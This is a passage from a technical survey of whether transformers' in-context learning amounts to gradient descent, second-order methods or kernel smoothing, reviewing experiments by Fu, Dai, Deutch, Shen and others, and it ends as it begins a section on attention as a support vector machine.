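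Between layers 3 and 9, each layer added roughly three Newton iterations. By the arithmetic above, that is like multiplying the number of gradient steps by about eight each time. Fu and colleagues found that some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The last few layers essentially computed least squares. A model taking one plain gradient step per layer would approach that solution much more slowly.

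They repeated the experiment with inputs whose variance was 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations. The directions changed at random from prompt to prompt, so the model couldn't have relied on one stored preconditioner like the one in the single-layer theorems.

This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent in these models, but it doesn't identify the algorithm. BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, also progressed in step with the layers, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates some second-order method. They also prove that a transformer can run Newton's iteration, using one layer per iteration and eight extra layers. That construction replaces softmax with a different activation function and lets positions attend to later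 ones. The trained model also seems to do three iterations per layer rather than one, so the construction probably doesn't describe how it works.

The disagreement with von Oswald's group is partly about terminology. That group had already found that plain gradient descent fits deeper linear models poorly and had replaced it with GD++. Fu and colleagues cite later work in which a variant of gradient descent achieves second-order rates by implicitly approximating the inverse. They count this as support for their own claim, but it could equally support a broad version of the gradient-descent claim. The best description may also vary with the model. Akyürek and colleagues found in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) that trained models closely match gradient descent, ridge regression or exact least squares, depending on depth and noise.

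### Inputs unlike the training data

Fu and colleagues drew their training and test prompts from the same distribution. A model that had learned a general solver should also work on prompts from other distributions.

The single linear layer fails this test. If every input in the prompt, including the query, doubles in size while the hidden weights stay the same, the layer's formula gives about four times the correct answer, while least squares remains exact. Zhang and colleagues also trained GPT-2-style models on inputs with a fixed variance of 1. These models performed well on random variances that averaged 1, but not on variances four or nine times larger. Training on varied inputs helped, though the models still fell short of least squares at the largest scale. Their error also jumped when test prompts were longer than the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models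 were using position vectors that training had never updated.

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, report a similar failure in tests on trained transformers. Accuracy fell sharply when the prompt distribution changed, which they consider inconsistent with an algorithm such as least squares. They also found that inputs like those in training tend to produce internal vectors with the same two dominant directions, while unfamiliar inputs do not. This pattern, which they call a spectral signature, correlates strongly with low error. These results suggest that the learned procedure depends on the training distribution.

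Failure on larger inputs is evidence against least squares, but not necessarily against gradient descent. A fixed learning rate that suits small inputs is too large for big ones, so gradient descent would fail too. A better test is to change only the targets, which should leave gradient descent largely unaffected because the curvature of the loss doesn't change. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports this test for a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 equations and five unknowns. The transformer was brittle by comparison, and Naim and colleagues' results with larger coefficients suggest the same.

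Transformers are imprecise even without a shift. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that the squared error of transformers stopped improving at about $10^{-5}$, nine orders of magnitude worse than that of simple algorithms like gradient descent. These results don't contradict Fu and colleagues' measurements, since a network could stay close to Newton's iteration on familiar prompts and depart from it on others. But they do make "approximates" a better word than "implements" for what these networks do.

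### A prior that isn't centered on zero

All the single-layer theorems assume that the hidden weights average zero across tasks. *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) allows a nonzero average, $w_\star$. A sensible learner should then start from $w_\star$ and use the examples to correct it, but the standard setup puts a zero in the query's label slot, which amounts to an initial guess of zero.

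In one experiment, linear attention was trained with ten inputs and ten examples and compared with one gradient step starting from $w_\star$. The two matched only when $w_\star$ was zero, and the gap between them grew in proportion to the squared length of $w_\star$. Adding attention heads reduced the loss only up to 11 heads, one more than the number of inputs, and didn't close the gap. Replacing the zero that stands in for the test label with a trainable guess, $w^{\top}x_{\text{test}}$, closed it even with a single head.

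The gap makes sense because a single gradient step covers only part of the distance to the solution, and starting from zero makes that distance longer. But the comparison is with a version of gradient descent that is given the average task, so it doesn't rule out that the attention layer still takes some kind of gradient step from zero. Von Oswald's construction already included a starting weight, so the trainable guess restores something most later setups omit.

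The behavior on long prompts is less clear. Xie and colleagues state as a theorem that, as the number of examples goes to infinity, no non-trivial weights make the gradient of the loss vanish unless $w_\star$ is zero. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' formula. When training and test prompts are both long, that formula gives the right answer for any hidden weights, so the loss reaches its minimum of zero, where the gradient should vanish. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, but they concern short prompts.

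Xie and colleagues also gave two language models, from the Llama and Qwen families, a rough guess from a smaller model before asking them to rate how similar two sentences were. The guesses reduced the error, but they also gave the models extra information, so the improvement is weak evidence about gradient descent.

### Attempts to relax the other conditions

A second 2023 paper by von Oswald's group changed the training objective from scoring only one final answer to predicting the next token in synthetic sequences, which is closer to the auto-regressive setting in the group's original hypothesis. The paper is about mesa-optimization, an optimization procedure that a trained model runs internally. According to Fu and colleagues, it argues that transformers have a strong bias towards learning gradient-based routines. The data remained synthetic, so the paper did not narrow the gap between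 generated sequences and text.

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, restored the softmax and replaced regression with classification, which is closer to choosing the next token. They assume that all inputs have length one. In that case, the exponential of a dot product is proportional to a radial basis function kernel, a standard measure of similarity that falls off with distance. The layer's scores for the classes are then

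$$c_\eta\,\frac{\sum_i y_i \exp(x_i^{\top}x_{\text{test}}/\sigma^2)}{\sum_i \exp(x_i^{\top}x_{\text{test}}/\sigma^2)}$$

where $y_i$ marks the class of example $i$, $c_\eta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls off. The numerator is one gradient step from zero for a linear model that works on kernel features instead of the raw inputs. Dragutinović and colleagues treat the denominator as part of a learning rate that adapts to the context.

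With five classes and 100 examples, trained softmax layers behaved very much like this formula once its two constants were fitted. In some runs, the layers instead attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their classes. Softmax also did better than linear attention, mainly because training could adjust the width of the kernel.

The result addresses the most obvious objection to the original theorem, but it uses the term "gradient descent" loosely. An ordinary gradient descent step produces one updated model that can be applied to any query. Here the step size depends on the query, so no single update produces all the predictions. The fraction is also a form of kernel smoothing. The conditions still include one layer, one head, no feed-forward network, input and label in the same token, and training on synthetic tasks.

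*Transformers with Signatures* (2026) constructs a transformer in which each layer approximates one step of a method for the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to exactly zero. Attention takes the gradient step and the feed-forward network, which von Oswald's theorem leaves out, does the shrinking. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) and *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) build the exact least-squares formula for simple regression without iterating. The version with layer normalization includes training experiments, in which some models mainly used the constructed method but also relied on another mechanism to improve the fit. Since transformers can represent gradient steps, Newton's iteration and a closed formula, a construction alone can't establish which one a trained model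 uses.

### What is settled for regression

The claim holds for one linear attention layer trained on regression tasks with Gaussian inputs and hidden weights that average to zero. Later theorems strengthen the original result in this setting by proving that a gradient step, preconditioned if the inputs require it, is the best the layer can do, and that idealized training finds this solution from suitable initializations. The theorems don't establish this for models with several layers and unrestricted weights.

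One plain gradient step per layer is the wrong description of deep softmax transformers trained on the same kind of task. A second-order method fits better on familiar prompts, but the models' failures on unfamiliar ones make it doubtful that they run any standard solver in general. Repeating Fu and colleagues' layer-by-layer measurements on unfamiliar prompts could show whether the computation differs from the first layers onward or only in later layers.

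## "Language models implicitly perform gradient descent": the argument and the tests on real models

Most of the networks in these regression experiments had learned from synthetic examples. The best-known version of the claim for models trained on ordinary text comes from *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022). Its subtitle is "Language Models Implicitly Perform Gradient Descent as Meta-Optimizers", though "implicitly" was originally "secretly". Dai and colleagues use "meta-optimizer" to mean a pretrained model that produces updates to itself while it reads a prompt. They conclude that in-context learning is implicit finetuning. Ordinary finetuning trains a pretrained model further on examples of a task, which changes its weights.

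In Dai and colleagues' account, the examples update the language model itself, as finetuning would. In von Oswald's theorem, the layers update a small linear model that the transformer represents internally. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, call Dai and colleagues' version the strong correspondence and warn that using the term "gradient descent" for both hides the difference. The gradient of a linear model has a short formula, while the gradient of a language model depends on every layer.

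### Gradient descent written as attention

The argument starts with an identity about ordinary linear layers, which Dai and colleagues take from Aizerman and colleagues (1964) and Irie and colleagues (2022). Suppose gradient descent trains a layer with starting weights $W_0$ on the inputs $x'_1, \dots, x'_n$. Each input changes the weights by an outer product $\delta_i x_i'^{\top}$, the matrix of all products between an entry of $\delta_i$ and an entry of $x'_i$. Here $\delta_i$ is an error signal. It equals the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output for that input, times minus the learning rate. For a new input $x$, the trained layer computes

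$$(W_0 + \Delta W)\,x = W_0x + \Big(\sum_i \delta_i x_i'^{\top}\Big)x = W_0x + \sum_i \delta_i\,(x_i'^{\top}x)$$

The last sum is linear attention, with the new input as the query, the training inputs as the keys and the error signals as the values. This identity, known as the dual form of the layer, is exact and requires no assumptions about transformers. A linear layer trained by gradient descent therefore gives the same output as the untrained layer plus linear attention over its training examples.

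### Reading the equation backwards

Dai and colleagues then go in the other direction, from attention to gradient descent. When a language model answers a question that follows some worked examples, its attention covers the tokens of the examples, $X'$, and the earlier tokens of the question itself, $X$. They remove the softmax and the scaling factor "for ease of qualitative analysis", which lets them split the output for a query $q$ into two parts:

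$$W_VX(W_KX)^{\top}q + W_VX'(W_KX')^{\top}q = (W_{\text{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\,q$$

They call the first matrix the initial parameters, because it gives the layer's output in the zero-shot setting, where the prompt contains no examples. They call the second matrix the update, and they call the value vectors $W_Vx'_i$ "meta-gradients" by analogy with the error signals.

With the softmax in place, if a share $\lambda$ of the attention goes to the examples, the output is $(1-\lambda)$ times the zero-shot output plus $\lambda$ times an average of the examples' values. The examples therefore partly replace the zero-shot output rather than adding to it, and $\lambda$ changes with the query, so no single update matrix describes their effect. Dai and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that standard attention may be more complex than their relaxed version.

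A bigger problem would remain even if language models had no softmax. The error signals in the original identity came from a loss, but the value vectors in the reversed one only occupy the same place in the formula. For the earlier examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), with a starting weight of zero and the learning rate left out, gradient descent on the squared error changes the weight by $2\cdot1 + 4\cdot2 = 10$. If the value matrix copies the input instead of the label, the attention layer adds $1\cdot1 + 2\cdot2 = 5$. If the labels then change to −2 and −4, gradient descent changes the weight by −10, but the attention layer still adds 5 and moves the prediction the wrong way. In Dai and colleagues' terms, this layer also applies meta-gradients, and so does a layer with random weights.

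Any weight update is trivially a gradient step on some loss. For any matrix $M$, the loss $-\operatorname{tr}(M^{\top}W)$ has the gradient $-M$, so one step of size 1 adds exactly $M$ to the weights. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) derives weight changes that reproduce the effect of a prompt in Llama-style and Gemma-style models, and expresses them exactly as gradient steps on "a complex trace-loss objective". Such a result can be correct without showing that the objective is related to the task. For "gradient descent" to explain learning, the loss has to measure errors on the examples. Von Oswald's value matrix computes the model's current error, $W_0x_i - y_i$, but Dai and colleagues' equation has no counterpart to that subtraction.

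The two updates also differ in form. Using the same relaxed attention, Dai and colleagues write a finetuned head as

$$(W_V + \Delta W_V)\,XX^{\top}(W_K + \Delta W_K)^{\top}q$$

Multiplying this out gives an update in which every term contains $X$, the tokens of the question, whereas $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ contains only the tokens of the examples. The "initial parameters" also depend on the question, so they change from one question to the next. Above the first layer, they also differ from the matrix the model would have had without the examples, because the question's tokens have already attended to the examples in lower layers.

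Prompting and finetuning could still have similar effects in practice, whatever the algebra establishes. Most of Dai and colleagues' paper tests whether they do.

### Comparing prompts with finetuning

Dai and colleagues used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six text classification datasets. The task in SST2, SST5 and MR is to classify the sentiment of a sentence or review. In Subj it is to decide whether a sentence is subjective, in AGNews to identify the topic of a news story, and in CB to decide whether one statement follows from another. Prompts contained up to 32 labeled examples. For comparison, they finetuned the same models on the same examples in the same order, taking one step per example and changing only the key and value matrices.

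They list four properties that prompting and this kind of finetuning share: both perform gradient descent, use the same examples, see them in the same order and act on attention. *Gradient descent in activation space*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that these are things the authors "have defined to be the same". This seems right, because the last three follow from how the authors designed the finetuning and the first restates the reversed equation.

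The accuracies of the smaller model, in percent, already show a large difference:

| | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | AGNews | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 70.5 | 39.3 | 65.9 | 72.6 | 46.3 | 37.5 |
| Finetuned | 73.9 | 39.5 | 73.0 | 77.8 | 65.3 | 55.4 |
| Examples in the prompt | 92.7 | 45.0 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 57.1 |

On SST2, finetuning gains 3.4 points and prompting gains 22.2. Part of the gap may come from the selection of examples, since Dai and colleagues tried seven random seeds and kept the examples that worked best in the prompt. But they also tried 36 learning rates for finetuning. For SST5 on the smaller model, none of those rates beat the model without examples, and they needed a finer search to gain 0.2 points.

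They then computed four similarity scores:

| Score | What it measures | 1.3B | 2.7B | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rec2FTP | Of the questions that finetuning gets right and the zero-shot model gets wrong, the share that prompting also gets right | 85.6% | 89.4% | None given |
| SimAOU | Cosine similarity between the changes that prompting and finetuning make to a layer's attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
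| SimAM | Cosine similarity between attention scores on the question's own tokens, with prompting and after finetuning | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before finetuning |
| Kendall | Agreement between the two methods' rankings of the example tokens by attention | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random rankings |

The first score is the highest, but it measures only the share of finetuning's corrections that prompting also makes, not the reverse. A method with high accuracy also tends to score well on it. On SST2, the smaller model's score is 91.8 percent, close to its accuracy of 92.7 percent on the whole dataset.

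A cosine similarity of 0.186 corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular, so the overlap is real, but it is small. Only about 3 to 5 percent of the change's squared length lies in the direction of finetuning. The LessWrong essay points out that random changes are a weak baseline because they usually make a model worse, whereas prompting and finetuning both improve it. Two helpful changes might resemble each other whatever produced them, for instance because both make the model more likely to answer with one of the permitted labels.

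In the larger model, more than half of the average rise in SimAM comes from AGNews. Without that dataset, the average goes from 0.391 to 0.423. SimAM doesn't change on SST2 and falls slightly on CB. The Kendall scores mean that the two methods order about 60 percent of pairs of example tokens the same way, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Dai and colleagues also used the analogy to design a new attention layer. Gradient descent is often run with momentum, which keeps a running average of past gradients, so they added a running average of past value vectors to attention. They trained two 350-million-parameter models from scratch, one with the addition and one without. Average accuracy on six tasks with examples in the prompt rose from 51.9 to 54.7 percent. They present this as further support for their account, but also note that the change favors recent tokens, which was already known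 to help language models. The improvement can therefore be explained without gradient descent.

### Noise and untrained models

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found problems with the scores. For SimAOU, Dai and colleagues scaled each attention output to length one before subtracting the zero-shot output. Suppose that output is a vector $z$, and that prompting and finetuning each add unrelated noise, $r$ and $r'$. Let the noise vectors be perpendicular to $z$ and to each other, with squared length three times that of $z$. The outputs $z+r$ and $z+r'$ are then twice as long as $z$, and the scaled change from prompting is

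$$\frac{z+r}{2\lVert z\rVert} - \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert} = \frac{r-z}{2\lVert z\rVert}$$

The change from finetuning is the same with $r'$ in place of $r$. Both changes contain $-z$, which gives them a cosine similarity of 1/4, higher than either model's average score in the original paper. Without the scaling, the similarity would be zero.

This effect grows with the noise. If the noise makes the output $s$ times as long, the same calculation gives a similarity of $(s-1)/(2s)$. Noise as long as $z$ itself gives about 0.15, and very small noise gives almost zero. The calculation shows that the score can be misleading, but not how large the effect was in this case. Deutch and colleagues measured that separately. Their average for ordinary finetuning was 0.187 with the scaling, close to the original result, and 0.102 without it.

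They also changed SimAM to compare the changes in attention scores instead of the scores themselves. Otherwise, two methods that barely alter a model would look similar just because both leave the scores close to the original.

Their strongest test used models that cannot learn from a prompt. In-context learning appears only through pretraining, so any similarity in an untrained model must have another source. They tested one model with entirely random weights and another that kept only its trained embeddings and normalization layers. They also tried a modified form of gradient descent on the trained model. Averaging their results over the five datasets that all the tests share gives:

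| Model and method | Change in attention output | Change in attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, ordinary finetuning | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Trained embeddings only, ordinary finetuning | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained, ordinary finetuning | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Trained, layer-causal gradient descent | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The untrained models do at least as well as the trained one on attention outputs, so this score can't be evidence of something the model learned. The result is less clear for attention scores, where the trained model has the higher average, mostly because of SST5. Deutch and colleagues' summary that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones therefore fits the results for attention outputs better than those for attention scores.

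This removes much of the support for the strong correspondence but doesn't refute it. As Deutch and colleagues acknowledge, both measures assume that every layer applies gradient descent to the model. They could miss a correspondence that involves only some layers.

### Gradients from later layers

Deutch and colleagues also identify a mismatch in the order of computation. During finetuning, a layer's gradient depends on the layers above it, because they determine how changing that layer affects the final prediction. But when a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, a restriction Deutch and colleagues call layer causality.

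This objection is a good reason to doubt that each layer reproduces its own finetuning update, but it doesn't rule out every kind of internal gradient descent. A transformer can, in principle, run the backward pass of a smaller transformer during its own forward pass. Deutch and colleagues mention such a construction and say they know of no sign that this happens in real models. The objection also doesn't apply to von Oswald's construction, where each layer has all the information needed to compute the gradient of a linear model.

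To test how much the restriction matters, they designed layer-causal gradient descent. It converts each attention layer's output into a prediction of the next token, using the model's final normalization and output matrix. The layer then takes a gradient step on that prediction's error, with no information from later layers. The method goes through the examples one token at a time.

Across all six datasets, this raised the average similarity from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention scores. AGNews was an exception on both measures. On the original SimAM, the average fell from 0.435 to 0.283.

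The improvement suggests that layer causality matters, but it isn't strong evidence that language models use this method. The scores are still low, and the new updates were much larger than the ordinary ones, which may have affected the comparison. The two kinds of gradient descent also produced dissimilar updates, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 to 0.2 on most datasets. Deutch and colleagues compared their method with ordinary finetuning of untrained models. Running layer-causal gradient descent on untrained models would be a better control, since it would show whether the method also scores well where there is no in-context learning.

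### Sparse weights and the order of examples

Shen and colleagues criticize both lines of work in a 2024 ICML position paper. They associate the universal hypothesis, which covers all pretrained weights and tasks, with Dai and colleagues, and the existence hypothesis with von Oswald's and Akyürek's groups.

One of Shen and colleagues' arguments concerns the weights. If von Oswald's construction were scaled to the size of LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model with seven billion parameters, more than 99.99 percent of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero, as would about 75 percent of those in the value matrix. Shen and colleagues counted the near-zero weights in LLaMA and in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and found far fewer.

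However, the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. Consider a key matrix that reads the first of two coordinates and ignores the second:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

when the coordinates rotate by 45 degrees. The second matrix has no zeros, but if the tokens and the other matrices rotate too, the layer does exactly the same thing. A language model has no particular reason to store inputs and labels in separate coordinates, as the construction does for convenience. A better test would use properties that survive a rotation, such as the singular values of the product of the key and query matrices. In the construction, these are all either zero or equal to one another.

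The same reasoning weakens an argument based on GPT-J's training. Between training steps 310,000 and 380,000, the model's weights kept changing while its in-context accuracy stayed about the same. Shen and colleagues infer that in-context learning can't depend on one specific set of weights. That's correct, but many different sets of weights can carry out the same algorithm.

Their argument from the order of the examples is stronger. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples before taking a step, so their order makes no difference. Language models often give different answers when the examples in a prompt are reordered. Two procedures that always give the same output would respond to reordering in the same way, so in-context learning in these models is not full-batch gradient descent.

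Deutch and colleagues reply that order also matters in gradient descent when it takes the examples one at a time, as in Dai and colleagues' experiments. Shen and colleagues tested this with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch, and with Adam, a variant that adapts its step sizes. They gave LLaMA-7B the same eight AGNews examples in ten orders and measured how much the output probabilities varied. Prompting was considerably more sensitive to order than either optimizer. GPT-J and Qwen-7B showed a similar difference.

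This evidence is useful but less decisive than the argument about full batches. Shen and colleagues trained for up to 200 passes over the examples, measured every 20 passes, and found that sensitivity to order declined as training went on. Dai and colleagues' proposal involves a single pass, where one would expect order to matter most.

Order sensitivity can also come from the attention mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones. Suppose two of von Oswald's linear layers process the examples (1, 2) and (2, 2) with a learning rate of 0.1 and a query of 3. Without a mask, they predict 1.575 in either order. If each example can attend only to itself and earlier examples, they predict 1.605 in one order and 1.635 in the other. The masked layers therefore approximate gradient descent very closely but don't perform it exactly. So the argument from order sensitivity rules out an exact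 match with full-batch gradient descent, but not an approximate one.

### Finetuning LLaMA

Shen and colleagues also compared the two procedures directly. They gave LLaMA-7B one, two, four or eight examples from AGNews, CB, SST-2 or RTE, which is also a dataset about whether one statement follows from another, and then finetuned it on the same examples for 200 passes with four learning rates. Since von Oswald's account concerns a smaller model inside the transformer, they also tried updating only the value matrix of a single layer, either in the middle of the network or near the end.

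The tests compared prompting and finetuning on accuracy and on the ten most likely next tokens under each. Token overlap is the share of these tokens that appear in both lists. Another measure compares the probabilities of the shared tokens and gives a lower score when fewer tokens are shared. Prompting and finetuning differed clearly on all three measures, and updating a single layer did not remove the gap. On AGNews, the gap was about as large for GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) as for LLaMA-7B.

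Finetuning on so few examples worked badly:

| Finetuning accuracy | AGNews | CB | SST-2 | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 examples | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 512 examples | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

SST-2 and RTE each have two possible answers, so guessing between them would give an accuracy of about 0.5. With eight examples, the finetuned model did no better than guessing, partly because Shen and colleagues counted any answer outside the permitted labels as wrong. They attribute the poor results to overfitting. Finetuning needed hundreds of examples to reach the accuracy that prompting achieved with a few.

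The accuracy gap between prompting and finetuning could just mean that the finetuning run failed because of poor settings. But Dai and colleagues tuned finetuning for accuracy, used a single pass, and also found a large gap on most datasets. The LessWrong essay suggests why prompting might do so well with so little data. A language model may already know that Berlin is the capital of Germany, so the examples only have to show which kind of question to answer. Shen and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the model recognizes the task and then relies on what it knows.

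Shen and colleagues' own results show a weakness in comparing output tokens. Most pairs of models finetuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes had little overlap, even though all the models had learned by gradient descent. Low overlap with a prompted model therefore shows only that its output didn't match these particular runs, not that it was doing something other than gradient descent.

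With a single example, prompting had almost the same accuracy as one of the finetuning variants on every dataset. Shen and colleagues don't count this as support for equivalence, because the matching variant changed from dataset to dataset and the output probabilities still differed.

Shen and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with the universal hypothesis, but that hypothesis is easy to refute because a single task on a single pretrained model would be enough. They concede that it "may be too strong". It also goes well beyond von Oswald's theorem, and even that group's broader hypothesis doesn't claim that a transformer finetunes itself. Testing the broader hypothesis would require finding the internal model and its loss, and updating the value matrix of one layer is only a guess at where they might be. Shen and colleagues appropriately conclude only that the equivalence remains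 an open hypothesis.

### Tests on newer models

More recently, *IA2* (2025) also found differences between prompting and finetuning, in Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models with one to four billion parameters. If the two were equivalent, a model with examples in its prompt and a model finetuned on those examples should have similar internal activations when they produce an answer, but their activations were not aligned. The finetuned models had trained until convergence, so this test again compares prompting with thorough finetuning, not with a single step. The paper mainly proposes training a model to reproduce the activations of a prompted model, which improves later finetuning. This improvement would be hard to explain if ordinary finetuning already had the same effect as prompting.

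Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared language models with simple classifiers instead. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar labeled examples and gave them to GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-7B-Chat and two classifiers. The classifiers were logistic regression, a linear model that they used to represent gradient descent, and k-nearest neighbors, which takes a majority vote among the examples.

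With ten examples, every method scored 0.88 or 0.89 on AG News. On SST-2, the language models scored 0.90 to 0.93 and the classifiers 0.72 or 0.73. Narnoli and Surdeanu also measured how often two methods gave the same answer, corrected for chance. The language models agreed slightly more with nearest neighbors than with logistic regression. They take this as evidence that attention behaves more like nearest neighbors than like gradient descent.

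The contrast between gradient descent and nearest neighbors is less sharp than it sounds, because one gradient step from zero is a form of kernel smoothing, which is close to a weighted vote among neighbors. Logistic regression trained on ten examples differs from that single step, and Narnoli and Surdeanu acknowledge that a nonlinear model trained by gradient descent might match better. The result also varies by dataset. On SemEval-2019, a test of offensive-language detection, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.73 with 20 examples, logistic regression 0.61 and nearest neighbors 0.48.

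Language models agreed with the classifiers more when the examples were relevant to the question. For GPT-4o-mini and nearest neighbors with 20 examples, the correlation between relevance and agreement was 0.795. This correlation rests on six points, one for each dataset. Still, it fits the paper's suggestion that models rely on their earlier training when the examples don't help, which a classifier trained only on the examples can't do.

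Claims of equivalence have spread to other training methods. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) study prompts that contain a model's earlier answers and their scores. They prove that, with certain weights, attention can combine these answers in a way analogous to REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that gives more weight to actions with higher rewards. Unlike Dai and colleagues, they state in the abstract that the correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions. In experiments on several language models, attention to an example was strongly correlated with its score. This supports part of the mechanism, but a model could also attend more to high-scoring answers simply to imitate them.

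### Learning from surprise

The best evidence for a looser version of the claim comes from psycholinguistics. English speakers can say "the girl gave the boy the ball" or "the girl gave the ball to the boy". People who have just encountered one of these structures are more likely to use it themselves, which is called structural priming. The inverse frequency effect is that priming is stronger when the structure was unexpected, for example because the verb rarely appears in it.

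*Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) treats priming as a simple form of in-context learning and finds inverse frequency effects in language models too. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) explains that a less expected structure should produce a larger update if priming comes from learning from prediction errors, whereas surprise should make no difference if priming is only a brief activation of a recently used structure. According to Narnoli and Surdeanu, a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues used the same effect to argue that in-context learning involves an implicit error-driven mechanism like gradient descent.

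This evidence suggests that a prompt's influence depends on the model's prediction error, which is the part missing from Dai and colleagues' equation. But gradient descent isn't the only procedure with that property. Suppose a learner gives a structure probability $p$ and then encounters it. A gradient step on the usual log loss raises the log-odds by $\eta(1-p)$. A Bayesian learner whose initial estimate counts as much as $n$ past observations raises the probability itself by $(1-p)/(n+1)$. Both updates are larger when the structure was less expected, so we can't tell the two learners apart from the inverse frequency effect alone.

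## "Transformers as Support Vector Machines": a limit result for one attention layer

The claims about gradient descent concern what a transformer computes while it reads a prompt. In *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) instead study ordinary training, and they keep the softmax. They prove that, under certain conditions, the weights of one attention layer trained to classify sequences converge in direction to the solution of a support vector machine problem. The weights never settle at that solution because they keep growing as long as training continues.

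### Why logistic regression approaches a support vector machine

Suppose each data point $x_n$ has a label $y_n$, either 1 or −1, and a linear classifier predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. If some $w$ gets every label right, the data are linearly separable, and usually many other choices of $w$ work too. A hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) picks the one that solves

$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_n\,(w\cdot x_n) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } n$$

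This places the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest points. These points are the support vectors, and their distance from the boundary, $1/\lVert w\rVert$, is the margin. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that a large margin comes with guarantees about accuracy on new data.

Logistic regression minimizes $\sum_n \log(1+e^{-y_n(w\cdot x_n)})$, which has no margin term. Once $w$ separates the data, making it longer always lowers the loss, so no finite $w$ minimizes the loss and gradient descent lengthens $w$ forever. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of $w$ still converges to that of the SVM solution. Researchers call this an implicit bias because the loss falls to zero along many separating directions, and the training method determines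 which one $w$ approaches.

The bias comes from the exponential in the loss. A correctly classified point contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-y_n(w\cdot x_n)}$. If $y_n(w\cdot x_n)$ is 10 for one point and 20 for another, the first has about 22,000 times the weight of the second. Late in training, the points closest to the boundary therefore contribute nearly all of each update, and $w$ becomes a positive combination of them, which is also the form of the SVM solution.

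The drift is very slow. After $t$ steps the loss has fallen roughly as $1/t$, but for almost all datasets the distance from the SVM direction shrinks only as $1/\log t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million would lower the loss by a factor of about a thousand but only halve that distance. The bias also depends on the optimizer. Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam changes the bias, and Vaswani and colleagues trained the original transformer with Adam.

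### Separating tokens

The softmax contains an exponential too, so an attention layer might have a similar bias. To study this, Tarzanagh and colleagues give the layer a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and one query $z$, and train it to predict a label $Y$, which is 1 or −1. They combine the key and query matrices into a single matrix, $W = KQ^{\top}$, so the attention score of token $t$ is $x_t^{\top}Wz$. The output is

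$$f(X,z) = v\cdot\sum_t a_t x_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the softmax weight that token $t$ gets from its score. The prediction head $v$ is a vector that converts the weighted average of the tokens into a number whose sign is the predicted label. Training changes $W$ but not $v$.

Because the head is fixed, we can calculate in advance how much each token would help lower the loss. Tarzanagh and colleagues define the token score as $\gamma_t = Y\,(v\cdot x_t)$ and call the token with the highest score optimal. The layer's output is an average over tokens, so the loss is lowest when all the attention is on the optimal token. With finite weights, the softmax always leaves some attention on the other tokens, so the loss can only approach its lower limit as the weights grow without bound, as in logistic regression.

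The corresponding SVM problem, which they call Att-SVM, is

$$\min_W \lVert W\rVert_F \quad\text{subject to}\quad (x_{i,\text{opt}} - x_{it})^{\top}\,W z_i \ge 1$$

for every non-optimal token $t$ in every training sequence $i$. The Frobenius norm $\lVert W\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In words, $W$ is the smallest matrix that gives the optimal token in each sequence an attention score at least 1 higher than any other token's. The separation is between tokens within a sequence, whereas an ordinary SVM separates data points with different labels.

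The idea first appeared in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023). The attention layer in that paper was simpler, with a single trainable vector, shared by all sequences, in place of the query. The special classification token in some vision and language models works in roughly this way.

### An example with two tokens

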